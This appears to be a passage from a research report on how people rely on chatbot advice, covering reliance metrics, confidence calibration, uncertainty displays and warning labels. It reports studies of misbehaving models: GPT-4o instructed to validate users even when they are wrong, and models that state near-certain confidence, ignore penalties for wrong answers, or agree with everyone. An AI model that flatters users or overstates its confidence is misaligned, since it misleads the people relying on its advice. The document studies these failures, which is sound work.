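Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text-classifying program. They chose 16 reviews, half of which the program had misclassified. Some participants saw only the program's verdict, and others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 38.87% with highlighting and 29.59% without, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 69.45% with highlighting and 71.87% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

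Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people had not simply become more willing to accept advice, because self-reliance would then have fallen significantly too. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, since their figures are compatible with a drop in self-reliance of about 10 points. The ratios still help explain the change in accuracy. Between the first and second answers, accuracy rose by 2.45 points with highlighting and fell by 1.56 points without it, and the extra right answers came mainly from people correcting their own mistakes.

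Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, applied similar ratios to advice from GPT-4o. In one of their two tasks, 397 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, and then saw advice that the researchers had made wrong about half the time. When the advice differed from their own answer, people accepted 66% of the correct advice and 56% of the wrong advice. When the researchers highlighted words the model was uncertain about, acceptance fell to 52% for correct advice and 38% for wrong advice, although the drop for correct advice could be due to chance.

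Taken at face value, the highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and acceptance of correct advice by 14. Even if everyone who rejected wrong advice then got the answer right, by the break-even condition the highlighting would help only if the chatbot were right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements. A standard reminder to verify the advice did better than the invented warning: people accepted 71% of correct advice and 44% of wrong advice. Neither version changed accuracy significantly.

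Bo and colleagues also divide the acceptance rate for correct advice by the rate for wrong advice. A higher ratio does not always mean better decisions, because it does not reflect how much of the advice is correct. In the invented example, the general warning raises the ratio from 1.125 to 1.5 while accuracy falls from 66% to 60%. Bo and colleagues count it as good self-reliance when someone keeps a wrong answer instead of switching to a different wrong one. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases, so the two groups' self-reliance percentages are not comparable.

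All these ratios require knowing what the person thought before seeing the advice, and asking for that changes how people behave. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that committing to an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may become attached to their first answer. The results therefore describe people who have already thought about the question, and many chatbot users haven't.

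*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance or its failures. Sixteen reported accuracy and thirteen overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. An experiment that reported only overreliance would have made the hypothetical general warning look like a success.

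### Accepting too much advice, or the wrong advice

After seeing the advice, participants in Bo and colleagues' LSAT task were right 46.1% of the time. If they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the chatbot had it, they would have been right 62.1% of the time. Some of that gap can't be closed, because nobody can always tell which of two answers is right.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, set a fairer target: an ideal chooser who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's advice. She knows how likely each answer is to be right in a case like this one, but not which is right this time. This target fits the definition of decision quality. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time on tax questions and Ruth has no evidence against its answer, accepting it is reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong.

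Guo and colleagues compare four scores. The *baseline* is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. The *benchmark* is the ideal chooser's score. The third is the score of an ideal chooser who must accept the AI's advice as often as real users do but picks the best cases in which to accept it. The fourth is the real users' score.

Suppose users and a chatbot disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, 50 about tax and 50 about local prices. The chatbot is right on 90% of the tax questions and 30% of the price questions.

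- Always following the chatbot gives 45 + 15 = 60 right answers, and always following the users gives 40. The baseline is 60.
- The ideal chooser follows the chatbot on tax and the users on prices, which gives 45 + 35 = 80.
- Real users accept the chatbot's answer to 40 tax questions and 30 price questions, chosen without regard to which answers are right. They get 36 + 1 + 9 + 14 = 60.
- An ideal chooser who also had to accept 70 answers would take all 50 on tax and 20 on prices. She would get 45 + 6 + 21 = 72.

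The real users get 20 fewer answers right than the benchmark. They lose eight of those by accepting advice too often (80 − 72), which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. They lose the other 12 by accepting it in the wrong cases (72 − 60), which Guo and colleagues call *discrimination loss*. Dividing each loss by the distance between baseline and benchmark, also 20 here, gives 0.4 and 0.6. The same method works with money or health in place of right answers, so it can account for some mistakes doing more harm than others.

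The two losses need different measures. A general warning to be more careful can at best remove the reliance loss. To reduce the discrimination loss, users need to know that the chatbot is good at tax and poor at local prices.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people answered LSAT questions with an AI whose accuracy was similar to theirs. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did accept more advice than was ideal, but nearly all the lost accuracy came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. The participants had almost no chance of improving on the AI, so we can learn little about the explanations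 from their failure to do so.

This method has drawbacks for chatbots. It treats the decision as a choice between the user's answer and the AI's, but someone talking to a chatbot might combine the two or arrive at a third. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper estimate, which assumes the ideal chooser knew the patterns in the data in advance. They confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

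### When there is no right answer

Evaluators need substitutes for accuracy when they judge the part of a decision that depends on a person's values, and each of the four obvious substitutes can mislead them.

**Consistency with stated values.** Before the conversation, an evaluator can ask people how much each consideration matters to them, and later check whether their choice fits their answers. Suppose Ruth assigns weights of 50% to her manager, 30% to time with her mother and 20% to money, then rates each option out of 10 on all three.

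| | Manager | Time with mother | Money | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 1 | 9 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Bristol | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5.1 |

Moving to Bristol would be consistent with her values. But if she had given her manager and her mother 40% each, Leeds would score 5.0 and Bristol 4.6, and few people know their priorities to within 10 percentage points. The check also ignores anything missing from the list. If Ruth doesn't think of her mother until the chatbot asks, and then decides to stay in Leeds, she will seem to have acted against her stated values even though the conversation helped her.

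Asking people about their values after the conversation avoids that problem, but by then they may have adjusted their priorities to fit what they chose or what the chatbot favoured. A chatbot can also score well on consistency by agreeing with everyone. The chatbot in the donation experiment usually agreed with people, which would keep their choices consistent with their first thoughts even if those thoughts were poor.

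**Understanding of the options.** An evaluator can test whether Ruth knows what she would have left after tax and rent, and how likely the firm is to fail. These questions have right answers, so this is the most reliable of the four substitutes. The evaluator has to test her knowledge rather than ask her how much she learned, because people are poor judges of their own learning. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment with AI support in which how much people learned did not correlate with how competent they felt.

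But understanding may not affect the choice. In the Oxford trial, chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming possible conditions, yet no worse at choosing where to seek care. The evaluator also decides which facts to test. Ruth could get full marks on a quiz about pay, rent and the firm's accounts without ever having considered who would look after her mother.

An evaluator can measure **later regret** by asking people, months afterwards, whether they would make the same choice again. Their answers reflect things nobody thought to list beforehand, but they also reflect luck, so Ruth may regret a good decision if the Bristol firm closes. People may also persuade themselves that they chose well, and they never find out how the alternative would have gone.

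Comparing large groups evens out luck only if both groups take similar risks. Suppose a measure leads 100 more people to accept jobs like Ruth's, and the risk is worth taking for all of them. About ten will lose the job within a year and may well regret the move. If they had stayed, they would never have known what they missed. Regret could therefore be higher in the group that decided better. It also matters when people are asked, because someone who has just moved may miss home but feel differently a year later.

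**Confidence.** The easiest thing to ask is how sure people are that they chose well. Questions with known answers show how unreliable this is. In Bo and colleagues' LSAT task, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than when they had made the right call. If confidence can't identify good decisions where they can be checked, there is little reason to trust it where they can't. It could even count against a useful measure. A chatbot that asks Ruth about her mother may leave her less certain than one that congratulates her on the new job, and she would be right to be less certain. (How to score the chatbot's own stated confidence is a separate problem, which calibration metrics address.)

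Ratings of the experience are no better a guide. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, people who reported more connection to the AI, on a scale that included trust, made more accurate decisions but also accepted more wrong advice. The correlations were 0.26 and 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A high rating could therefore accompany either result.

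For a mixed decision like Ruth's, an evaluator can score the factual part for accuracy and harm, and test whether she understood the options. Consistency and regret can add evidence about the part that depends on her values. If these two measures conflict, combining them into a single score would hide the conflict. The evaluator would learn more by checking whether people's priorities changed during the conversation, or whether those who regret their choice were just unlucky.

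## Does it help when a chatbot says how sure it is?

A general warning can make people reject correct advice along with wrong advice. A statement of confidence could work better because it can differ from one answer to the next. If Ruth's chatbot had said it was 95% sure of the Bristol rent but only 40% sure that she would be £2,000 better off, she would have known which figure to check.

A chatbot's stated confidence helps Ruth only if it is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones and she makes good use of it. Either condition can fail even when the other is met.

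### How to score stated confidence

A chatbot is well calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, 90% of those it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and so on. To measure how far a chatbot falls short, researchers usually sort its answers into groups by stated confidence. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

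ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) · |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

The *Brier score* can be calculated without grouping answers. Each correct answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. A correct answer given with 70% confidence scores 0.3², or 0.09, and a wrong one given with the same confidence scores 0.7², or 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a chatbot that always says "50%" scores 0.25 however often it is right.

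Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time and says "70%" every time. Its ECE is 0, so it is perfectly calibrated. But Ruth can't tell whether the £2,000 figure is one of the 70% that are correct or the 30% that are wrong, because the chatbot has no *discrimination*. The usual metric for discrimination is the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

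The following three invented chatbots each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right.

| Chatbot | What it says, and how often it is right | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | "70%" on all 1,000 (700 right) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Informative | "90%" on 600 (540 right), "40%" on 400 (160 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Overconfident | "100%" on the same 600, "80%" on the same 400 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

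The uniform and informative chatbots have the same ECE, while the informative and overconfident ones have the same AUC because they rank their answers in the same order. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both worsen the Brier score, so it doesn't show which problem a chatbot has. The overconfident chatbot gets the worst Brier score of the three, yet it would be more useful than the uniform one to someone who had learned that its "80%" answers are right 40% of the time. Few users see enough answers with known outcomes to learn this, so calibration matters as well as discrimination.

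Discrimination is valuable mainly because it helps people choose which answers to check. Suppose users have time to check 400 of the 1,000 answers with a calculator that is always right. With the uniform chatbot, they can only choose at random and end up with 820 right answers. With the informative chatbot, they check the 400 doubtful answers and end up with 940 right answers.

If they can't check, confidence is worth much less. Let *r* be a user's chance of finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, as in the earlier accuracy formula. When the chatbot's calibrated confidence is *c*, accepting the answer gives her a chance *c* of being right, and rejecting it gives her a chance (1 − *c*)·*r*. She should therefore reject it only if

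*c* < *r* / (1 + *r*)

If *r* is one half, the threshold is one third. She should then accept even the informative chatbot's 40% answers, because she would do worse on her own. Knowing the confidence therefore doesn't change her decision.

### Where the number comes from

Developers can read a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. For a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities of the letters A to D at the point where the model answers and rescale them to add up to 1. If C then has 0.46, the model's confidence in C is 46%. For a question with a short open answer, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both methods on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and Google's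 PaLM 2, all of which are now old. The AUCs were between 0.746 and 0.781, slightly below the informative chatbot's.

This method works less well for ordinary advice. "You would be £240 worse off" and "the move would cost you £240 a year" mean the same thing, but the model divides its probability between them and so looks less sure than it is. Many chatbots also reason at length before they answer. The chatbot's uncertainty is then spread over the whole chain of reasoning, so the probability of the final word reflects little of it (Kumaran, 2026, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*). Companies also often don't give outsiders access to the probabilities.

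A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any chatbot and users can read the result, but the replies can be useless. When Kumaran asked Google's Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on one set of exam questions, more than 98% of its ratings were 100.

A model may also use a phrase such as "very likely" differently from its readers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of 115 phrases and the probabilities people attach to them, based on an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then calculated the probabilities for these phrases that would best predict whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were correct. People take "almost certain" to mean about 92%, but the best-fitting value for GPT-4o was 68%. For "very likely" the two values were 85% and 36%. The fitted values are not the share of answers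 that were correct, and those for rare phrases can be unreliable. The value for "likely" was zero, which is hard to take literally. Still, the general finding is plausible, so a user who reads GPT-4o's phrases in the ordinary way could be badly misled.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If the chatbot tells Ruth in nine runs out of ten that she would be £240 worse off, its measured confidence in that answer is 90%. Software has to recognise when differently worded answers mean the same thing, and the repeated runs take extra time and money. The method also can't detect a mistake that the chatbot makes every time. If the chatbot leaves out tax in all ten runs, its measured confidence in the £2,000 will be 100%.

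Models may contain better information about their accuracy than they express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple statistical tool to predict, from a model's internal activity, how often the model would answer a question correctly. The predictions were well calibrated, but the pattern of activity that carried this information had almost nothing in common with the pattern behind the model's stated confidence. The paper also describes a way to make stated confidence more accurate by adjusting the internal activity, so at least part of the problem may be fixable.

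### What stated confidence tracks

If a chatbot's stated confidence doesn't closely follow correctness, it may follow something else. Kumaran tested this with eight models. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and either committed to it, supposedly sending it to a user, or replaced it with "I don't know".

A model's stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would commit to an answer, rather than withhold it, than of whether the answer was correct. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and instructions, the AUC was higher for commitment by 0.16 on average. The decisions to commit weren't a good guide to correctness either. The four models that answered without first reasoning withheld wrong answers more often than correct ones, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points.

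This gap could arise even if stated confidence were a real but imprecise estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer below 60% confidence and gave the rest, its confidence would perfectly predict whether it committed to an answer, however often its answers were wrong. To rule this out, Kumaran statistically removed the part of stated confidence that the word probabilities could account for. If the remainder were noise, it should predict neither commitment nor correctness. In models that answered without reasoning first, it still predicted commitment (median AUC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUC 0.49). The test assumes that word probabilities capture nearly all of a model's evidence about whether it is right. That is reasonable for these models but doubtful for those that reason first, where stated confidence sometimes predicted correctness better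 than word probabilities did.

When a chatbot says it is 90% sure of an answer, the figure partly reflects how readily it will stick to that answer. Ruth would be taking a risk if she read it as a 90% chance that the answer is correct.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models hold back when they are unsure and a mistake is heavily penalized. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining to answer scored 0. If a model's confidence is *c*, its expected score from answering is *c* − (1 − *c*)·λ, so it should answer only if *c* is at least λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 10 points, it should answer only if it is at least 91% sure.

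The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points, but the models still answered almost everything. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5 mini averaged −0.537 under high penalties, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. When the researchers applied the rule themselves, using the model's stated confidence, its score rose to −0.087. All ten models improved this way.

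Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the models' confidence is informative, but every model still scored below the zero it would have earned by declining every question. The confidence figures were too high even for a rule that used them correctly. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, and its ECE was 0.499, meaning its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. The ten Brier scores ranged from 0.332 to 0.791, all worse than the 0.25 a model would have scored by saying "50%" every time.

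Those figures are weak evidence of how well a current chatbot would judge its answer to a question about take-home pay, because they come from some of the hardest questions available and stronger models have appeared since. The models' failure to respond to penalties is more worrying for advice, because a level of confidence that is good enough for choosing a restaurant can be far too low for choosing a dose of medicine. Until models adjust to the stakes themselves, developers would be safer setting the confidence threshold in separate software, or showing users the confidence and letting them decide.

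### What people make of it

Steyvers and colleagues compared models' confidence in their answers, measured by the probabilities the models assigned to them, with people's confidence in those answers. They recruited 301 American adults and gave each 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated how likely the answer was to be correct without seeing the model's own probability. In the multiple-choice part, they also chose an answer themselves, so the experiment measured decisions as well as perceptions.

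When people saw the models' normal explanations, the AUC of their estimates was about 0.59 or 0.60, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' probabilities. The models had information that could have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their explanations didn't convey it. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

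In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. People thought an answer was more likely to be correct when the wording was more confident. To simulate a chatbot that expressed its confidence accurately, the researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's probability. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating correct from wrong answers.

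People's own answers were no more accurate in the matched cases, even though they now had a better idea of when the model was wrong. Most of the questions required specialist knowledge that the participants lacked. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they gave a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. By the threshold derived above, people in this position should usually accept even a doubtful answer. The experiment asked them to use only their own knowledge and the model's response, so they had no opportunity to look something up when accurate confidence gave them good reason to.

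### Wording and detail

How a chatbot phrases its uncertainty affects how much people rely on its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarises an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) that compared first-person and impersonal hedges. When the model was wrong, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on it more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. But if a chatbot hedged every answer in the first person, the phrase would work like the general warning in the earlier example.

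Villavicencio and colleagues ran their own experiment on how detailed the information should be. A chatbot's reply often contains several claims, and it may be on firm ground with some and not others. The researchers recruited American graduates with no medical job and gave them eight hard medical questions, each with a prepared answer from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search Google before making a two-way choice, so unlike the people in Steyvers and colleagues' study, they could follow up their doubts. After exclusions there were 192 participants, 48 in each of four groups. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of the following:

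- a single score for the whole reply, shown as a bar
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for each step
- the reply itself, with uncertain words highlighted in red

| What participants saw | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Single score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
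| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

(These are estimates from statistical models, so the columns don't fit together exactly.)

None of the three displays improved accuracy, and the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a modest improvement, though, because the researchers chose the number of participants to detect a doubling of the odds, which here would mean a rise in accuracy from about 66% to about 79%.

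People who saw the diagram opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without leaving the page. But these people weren't more accurate, so the diagram may only have made them feel they had checked the answer. People who saw either the diagram or the single score were also less confident in their own answers. Lower confidence without better choices does users little good, unless they were overconfident before.

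Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the chatbot more often, by about 6 percentage points. Bo and colleagues found the opposite with similar highlighting on law-school admission questions. Here, agreement rose about equally for correct and wrong advice, so accuracy barely changed when half the advice was wrong. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the same shift would have raised accuracy by nearly 5 points, because people would have accepted more advice of every kind without getting better at noticing which advice was bad. Testing a display only on equal numbers of right and wrong answers can therefore be misleading about its effect in practice.

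The experiment can't show whether the level of detail caused these differences, because each display also had a different visual design. The source of the uncertainty information varied too: the single score and the step scores came from asking the model, while the highlighting came from word probabilities. The researchers deliberately kept this information as unreliable as it normally is, rather than selecting answers for which it was accurate. They suspect that the model's overconfidence is one reason accuracy didn't improve. The study is therefore a fair test of displays one could have built with GPT-4o mini, but we can't learn much from it about what accurate confidence could achieve.

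More detail also gives users more to do. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that someone who reads a long reply with several uncertain passages still has to work out which of them matter for her task. If the chatbot flagged the name of Ruth's tax allowance and the Bristol rent as equally uncertain, only the rent would be worth checking.

### Labels, percentages and sources

The largest of these studies, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), measured people's perceptions but not their decisions. It surveyed 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, correctly or incorrectly, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots included a high or low confidence rating, as a label, a chat bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others showed icons for sources,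 with or without a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach", and a control group saw only the answer. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, then rated their trust again after learning whether the answer was right.

The effects were small. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence indicator at 3.77 and those with a low-confidence indicator at 3.62. Ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by almost the same amount, 3.77 against 3.62 in the same groups. An arbitrary label therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. The label's effect didn't depend on whether the answer was right, and it also applied to the medical question, where the wrong answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg, five times the correct one.

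Source icons did slightly better than some of the confidence indicators. People who saw them trusted the chatbot more at first than people who saw percentages, by about 0.16 standard deviations, and had a better overall impression of it. People also trusted the chatbot more with plain high or low labels than with percentages. Those who saw source icons with a sentence about confidence were more likely to say they had enough information to judge the answer than those who saw a confidence bubble. But these comparisons are between indicators, which often did no better than the answer alone. Participants saw only icons, so these results don't show what happens when people open and read the sources.

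Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust or their overall impression of the chatbot. Correctness now had a very large effect, with trust 1.9 standard deviations higher after a right answer than after a wrong one. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that indicators may have limited impact in practice. The small effects before people learned the answer support that conclusion, but their disappearance afterwards doesn't, because a confidence indicator is meant to help people who don't yet know whether an answer is right. Someone who has just learned the correct dose no longer needs it.

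A more important limitation is that the researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right. They had to do this to separate the two effects, but it meant that participants couldn't use the confidence to tell good answers from bad ones. The study therefore can't show whether accurate confidence would help.

On average, people's trust fell further when they had seen high confidence than low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should therefore err on the side of caution. That might protect a company's reputation but, like a general warning, could also lead people to reject correct advice.

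The team also interviewed eight chatbot users, who interpreted confidence figures very differently. Some took a figure as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from a source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings in the same interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but the belief that the chatbot has already checked is dangerous because it gives users a reason not to check, even when an "85%" is well calibrated. Another interviewee used confidence more sensibly, to decide "how much research I should put in myself".

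### When confidence can improve a decision

In some experiments from before large language models, cited by Warren and colleagues, people performed better when they were shown a system's confidence as a number. Villavicencio and colleagues cite similar findings, including an experiment by Lee and Tok with a visual display of uncertainty, but point out that most of this evidence comes from classification, in which an AI system assigns each case to a category and attaches one probability to it. If a program labels a hotel review as fake with 80% probability, the 80% clearly refers to that label. A chatbot's reply to Ruth might contain a tax rate, a rent, a guess about the firm's prospects and a recommendation, and a single probability can't describe them all.

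That difference in format probably isn't the whole explanation. Steyvers and colleagues used single answers to multiple-choice questions, and accurate confidence still didn't help, because the participants had no better answer of their own. Villavicencio and colleagues let people look things up, but the confidence they were shown was often wrong. A good test for chatbots would use confidence with known discrimination and give people a reliable way to check answers, but not enough time to check them all. In the invented example, accurate confidence led to 120 more right answers in 1,000 under those conditions, with no more checking than before.

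Ruth's tax question meets most of these conditions. It has one right answer, she can check it with a tax calculator in a minute, and she has too much else to think about to check every figure. A useful chatbot would tell her it was unsure about the £2,000 and what to do about it, for example: "I'm not sure I've deducted tax correctly, so put both salaries into a tax calculator before you rely on this."

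Confidence has no such meaning for the part of the decision that depends on her values. If a chatbot says it is 80% sure that she should move to Bristol, nobody can check whether such recommendations are correct 80% of the time, because there is no agreed correct answer. Yet in Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 58% said the same of advice about relationships and family. For those questions, a chatbot can honestly say how sure it is of the facts, but a percentage attached to the recommendation would only look like a measurement.

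## Do warnings, explanations and sources help people catch bad advice?

Even if Ruth learns that the chatbot is unsure about the £2,000, she doesn't have the right figure. To catch the mistake, she has to suspect it, check it, find the error and then change her plan. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates these steps in a review of 18 studies. (Hallucinations are false but plausible statements by an AI system.) Nearly all the studies recorded whether people followed the advice, but few recorded whether anyone was suspicious or checked. So when a measure fails, we often can't tell at which step.

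As the earlier example showed, a general warning such as "Chatbots can make mistakes" can make people less likely to accept advice, whether it is good or bad. Explanations and sources could help users tell good advice from bad by letting them check the reasoning and the facts. If the chatbot shows how it calculated the £2,000, Ruth may notice that it left out tax. A link to the government's tax rates would let her check the facts.

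### A disclaimer, highlighting and a hidden answer

Bo and colleagues also tested a third measure in addition to the reminder to verify and the highlighted words, whose results on logic questions appeared earlier. Their 397 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas were in one jar (403) and how many jellybeans were in another (856). In both tasks, they answered before and after seeing GPT-4o's advice. They were paid $1.28, plus a bonus of up to 26 cents for good answers.

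Each participant saw one of four versions of the advice, chosen at random. Three of these, described earlier, were plain advice (the control), advice with the reminder (the disclaimer) and advice with highlighting. The fourth, the implicit answer, gave arguments for an answer without stating it or, for the jar, gave the calculation without its last step.

| Version | Logic: accepted correct advice | Logic: accepted wrong advice | Jars: accepted helpful advice | Jars: accepted unhelpful advice |
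|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

(The figures leave out cases in which the advice matched the person's first answer. For the jars, any move towards the chatbot's number counts as acceptance.)

On the logic questions, all three measures lowered acceptance of wrong advice, by 12 to 19 percentage points. Only the disclaimer, a single line of text, did so without also lowering acceptance of correct advice and significantly improved the ratio between the two acceptance rates. The evidence for this improvement is thin. Chance alone would produce it about 4% of the time, and Bo and colleagues tested this ratio twelve times across the two tasks, so one such result could easily be luck. It also comes from only two questions. The researchers had asked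 participants not to consult anything else, so people who read the disclaimer's reminder to verify could only think harder.

The disclaimer had less effect in the jar task. If acceptance means fully adopting the chatbot's number, the disclaimer reduced acceptance of unhelpful advice from 32% to 21% and of helpful advice from 47% to 39%, though the second drop could be chance. None of the measures significantly changed accuracy in either task.

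The implicit answer had bigger drawbacks. On the jar task, people had to finish the sum themselves, and many apparently didn't, since they ignored both helpful and unhelpful advice. Relative to the time they took on their first estimate, people who saw this version also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group. The tradeoff was better on the logic questions. By the earlier break-even condition, the implicit answer would improve accuracy there if the chatbot were right in fewer than about 70% of disagreements, but only if everyone who rejected wrong advice then found the right answer.

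On the logic questions, confidence rose more after poor decisions about the advice than after good ones. This difference was significant by itself only with highlighting, although the highlighted words should have made people doubt the weakest advice. The disclaimer did better here too, since among people who switched to the chatbot's answer, confidence rose less when that answer was wrong. On the jars, confidence rose more after good decisions than after poor ones only with the implicit answer. Participants also found the advice less helpful with any of the three measures than without.

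### The case for warnings

A warning costs a company almost nothing to add and takes a few seconds to read. The company doesn't need a better model or a reliable estimate of the model's confidence, and people who have never heard that chatbots make things up ought to be told. Bo and colleagues think a disclaimer may work best for new or occasional users, because people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

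The evidence on behaviour is weaker than these arguments. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other. They changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases when the feedback came with a prominent warning and 15.3% when it came without one.

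The title overstates this result. Given the confidence interval, the warning could have roughly halved the share of changed diagnoses or roughly doubled it. Students also rarely took the advice in the first place, so there was little for the warning to prevent. And because the researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, a changed diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy in a larger experiment. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4o to treat the user's behaviour as justified, and 2,610 people talked to it about a real quarrel. Some saw no banner above the chat, and some saw only a statement that the chatbot was AI. Others read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and some of them also read a sentence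 about harm to relationships and well-being.

Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two specific banners lowered trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. People who saw these banners were also less convinced that they had been in the right, by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, but these differences could be due to chance. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but not how much it influences them.

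That contrast is smaller than it sounds, because 0.09 is close to 0.11. The banners did very little for people whose chatbot told them they were right. A small benefit is still possible, though, because the intervals for people's belief that they were right extend to about 0.20, above the 0.15 that the researchers had decided in advance would be large enough to matter. The result for making amends is firmer, at least for the most severe banner, where the interval rules out an improvement of 0.15 in people's willingness to apologise or change.

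Warnings about specific weaknesses may work better than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues rate general warnings as the weakest of the measures they reviewed. But they cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people caught more errors after reading descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail. The warning "I often leave out tax when I compare salaries" would be far more useful to Ruth than "I can make mistakes".

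A general warning may not protect the company either. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot had misled a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the correct information was available elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected these arguments and held the airline responsible. A warning is still worth displaying because it costs little, but it is a poor safeguard to rely on.

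### Explanations persuade, sources help a little

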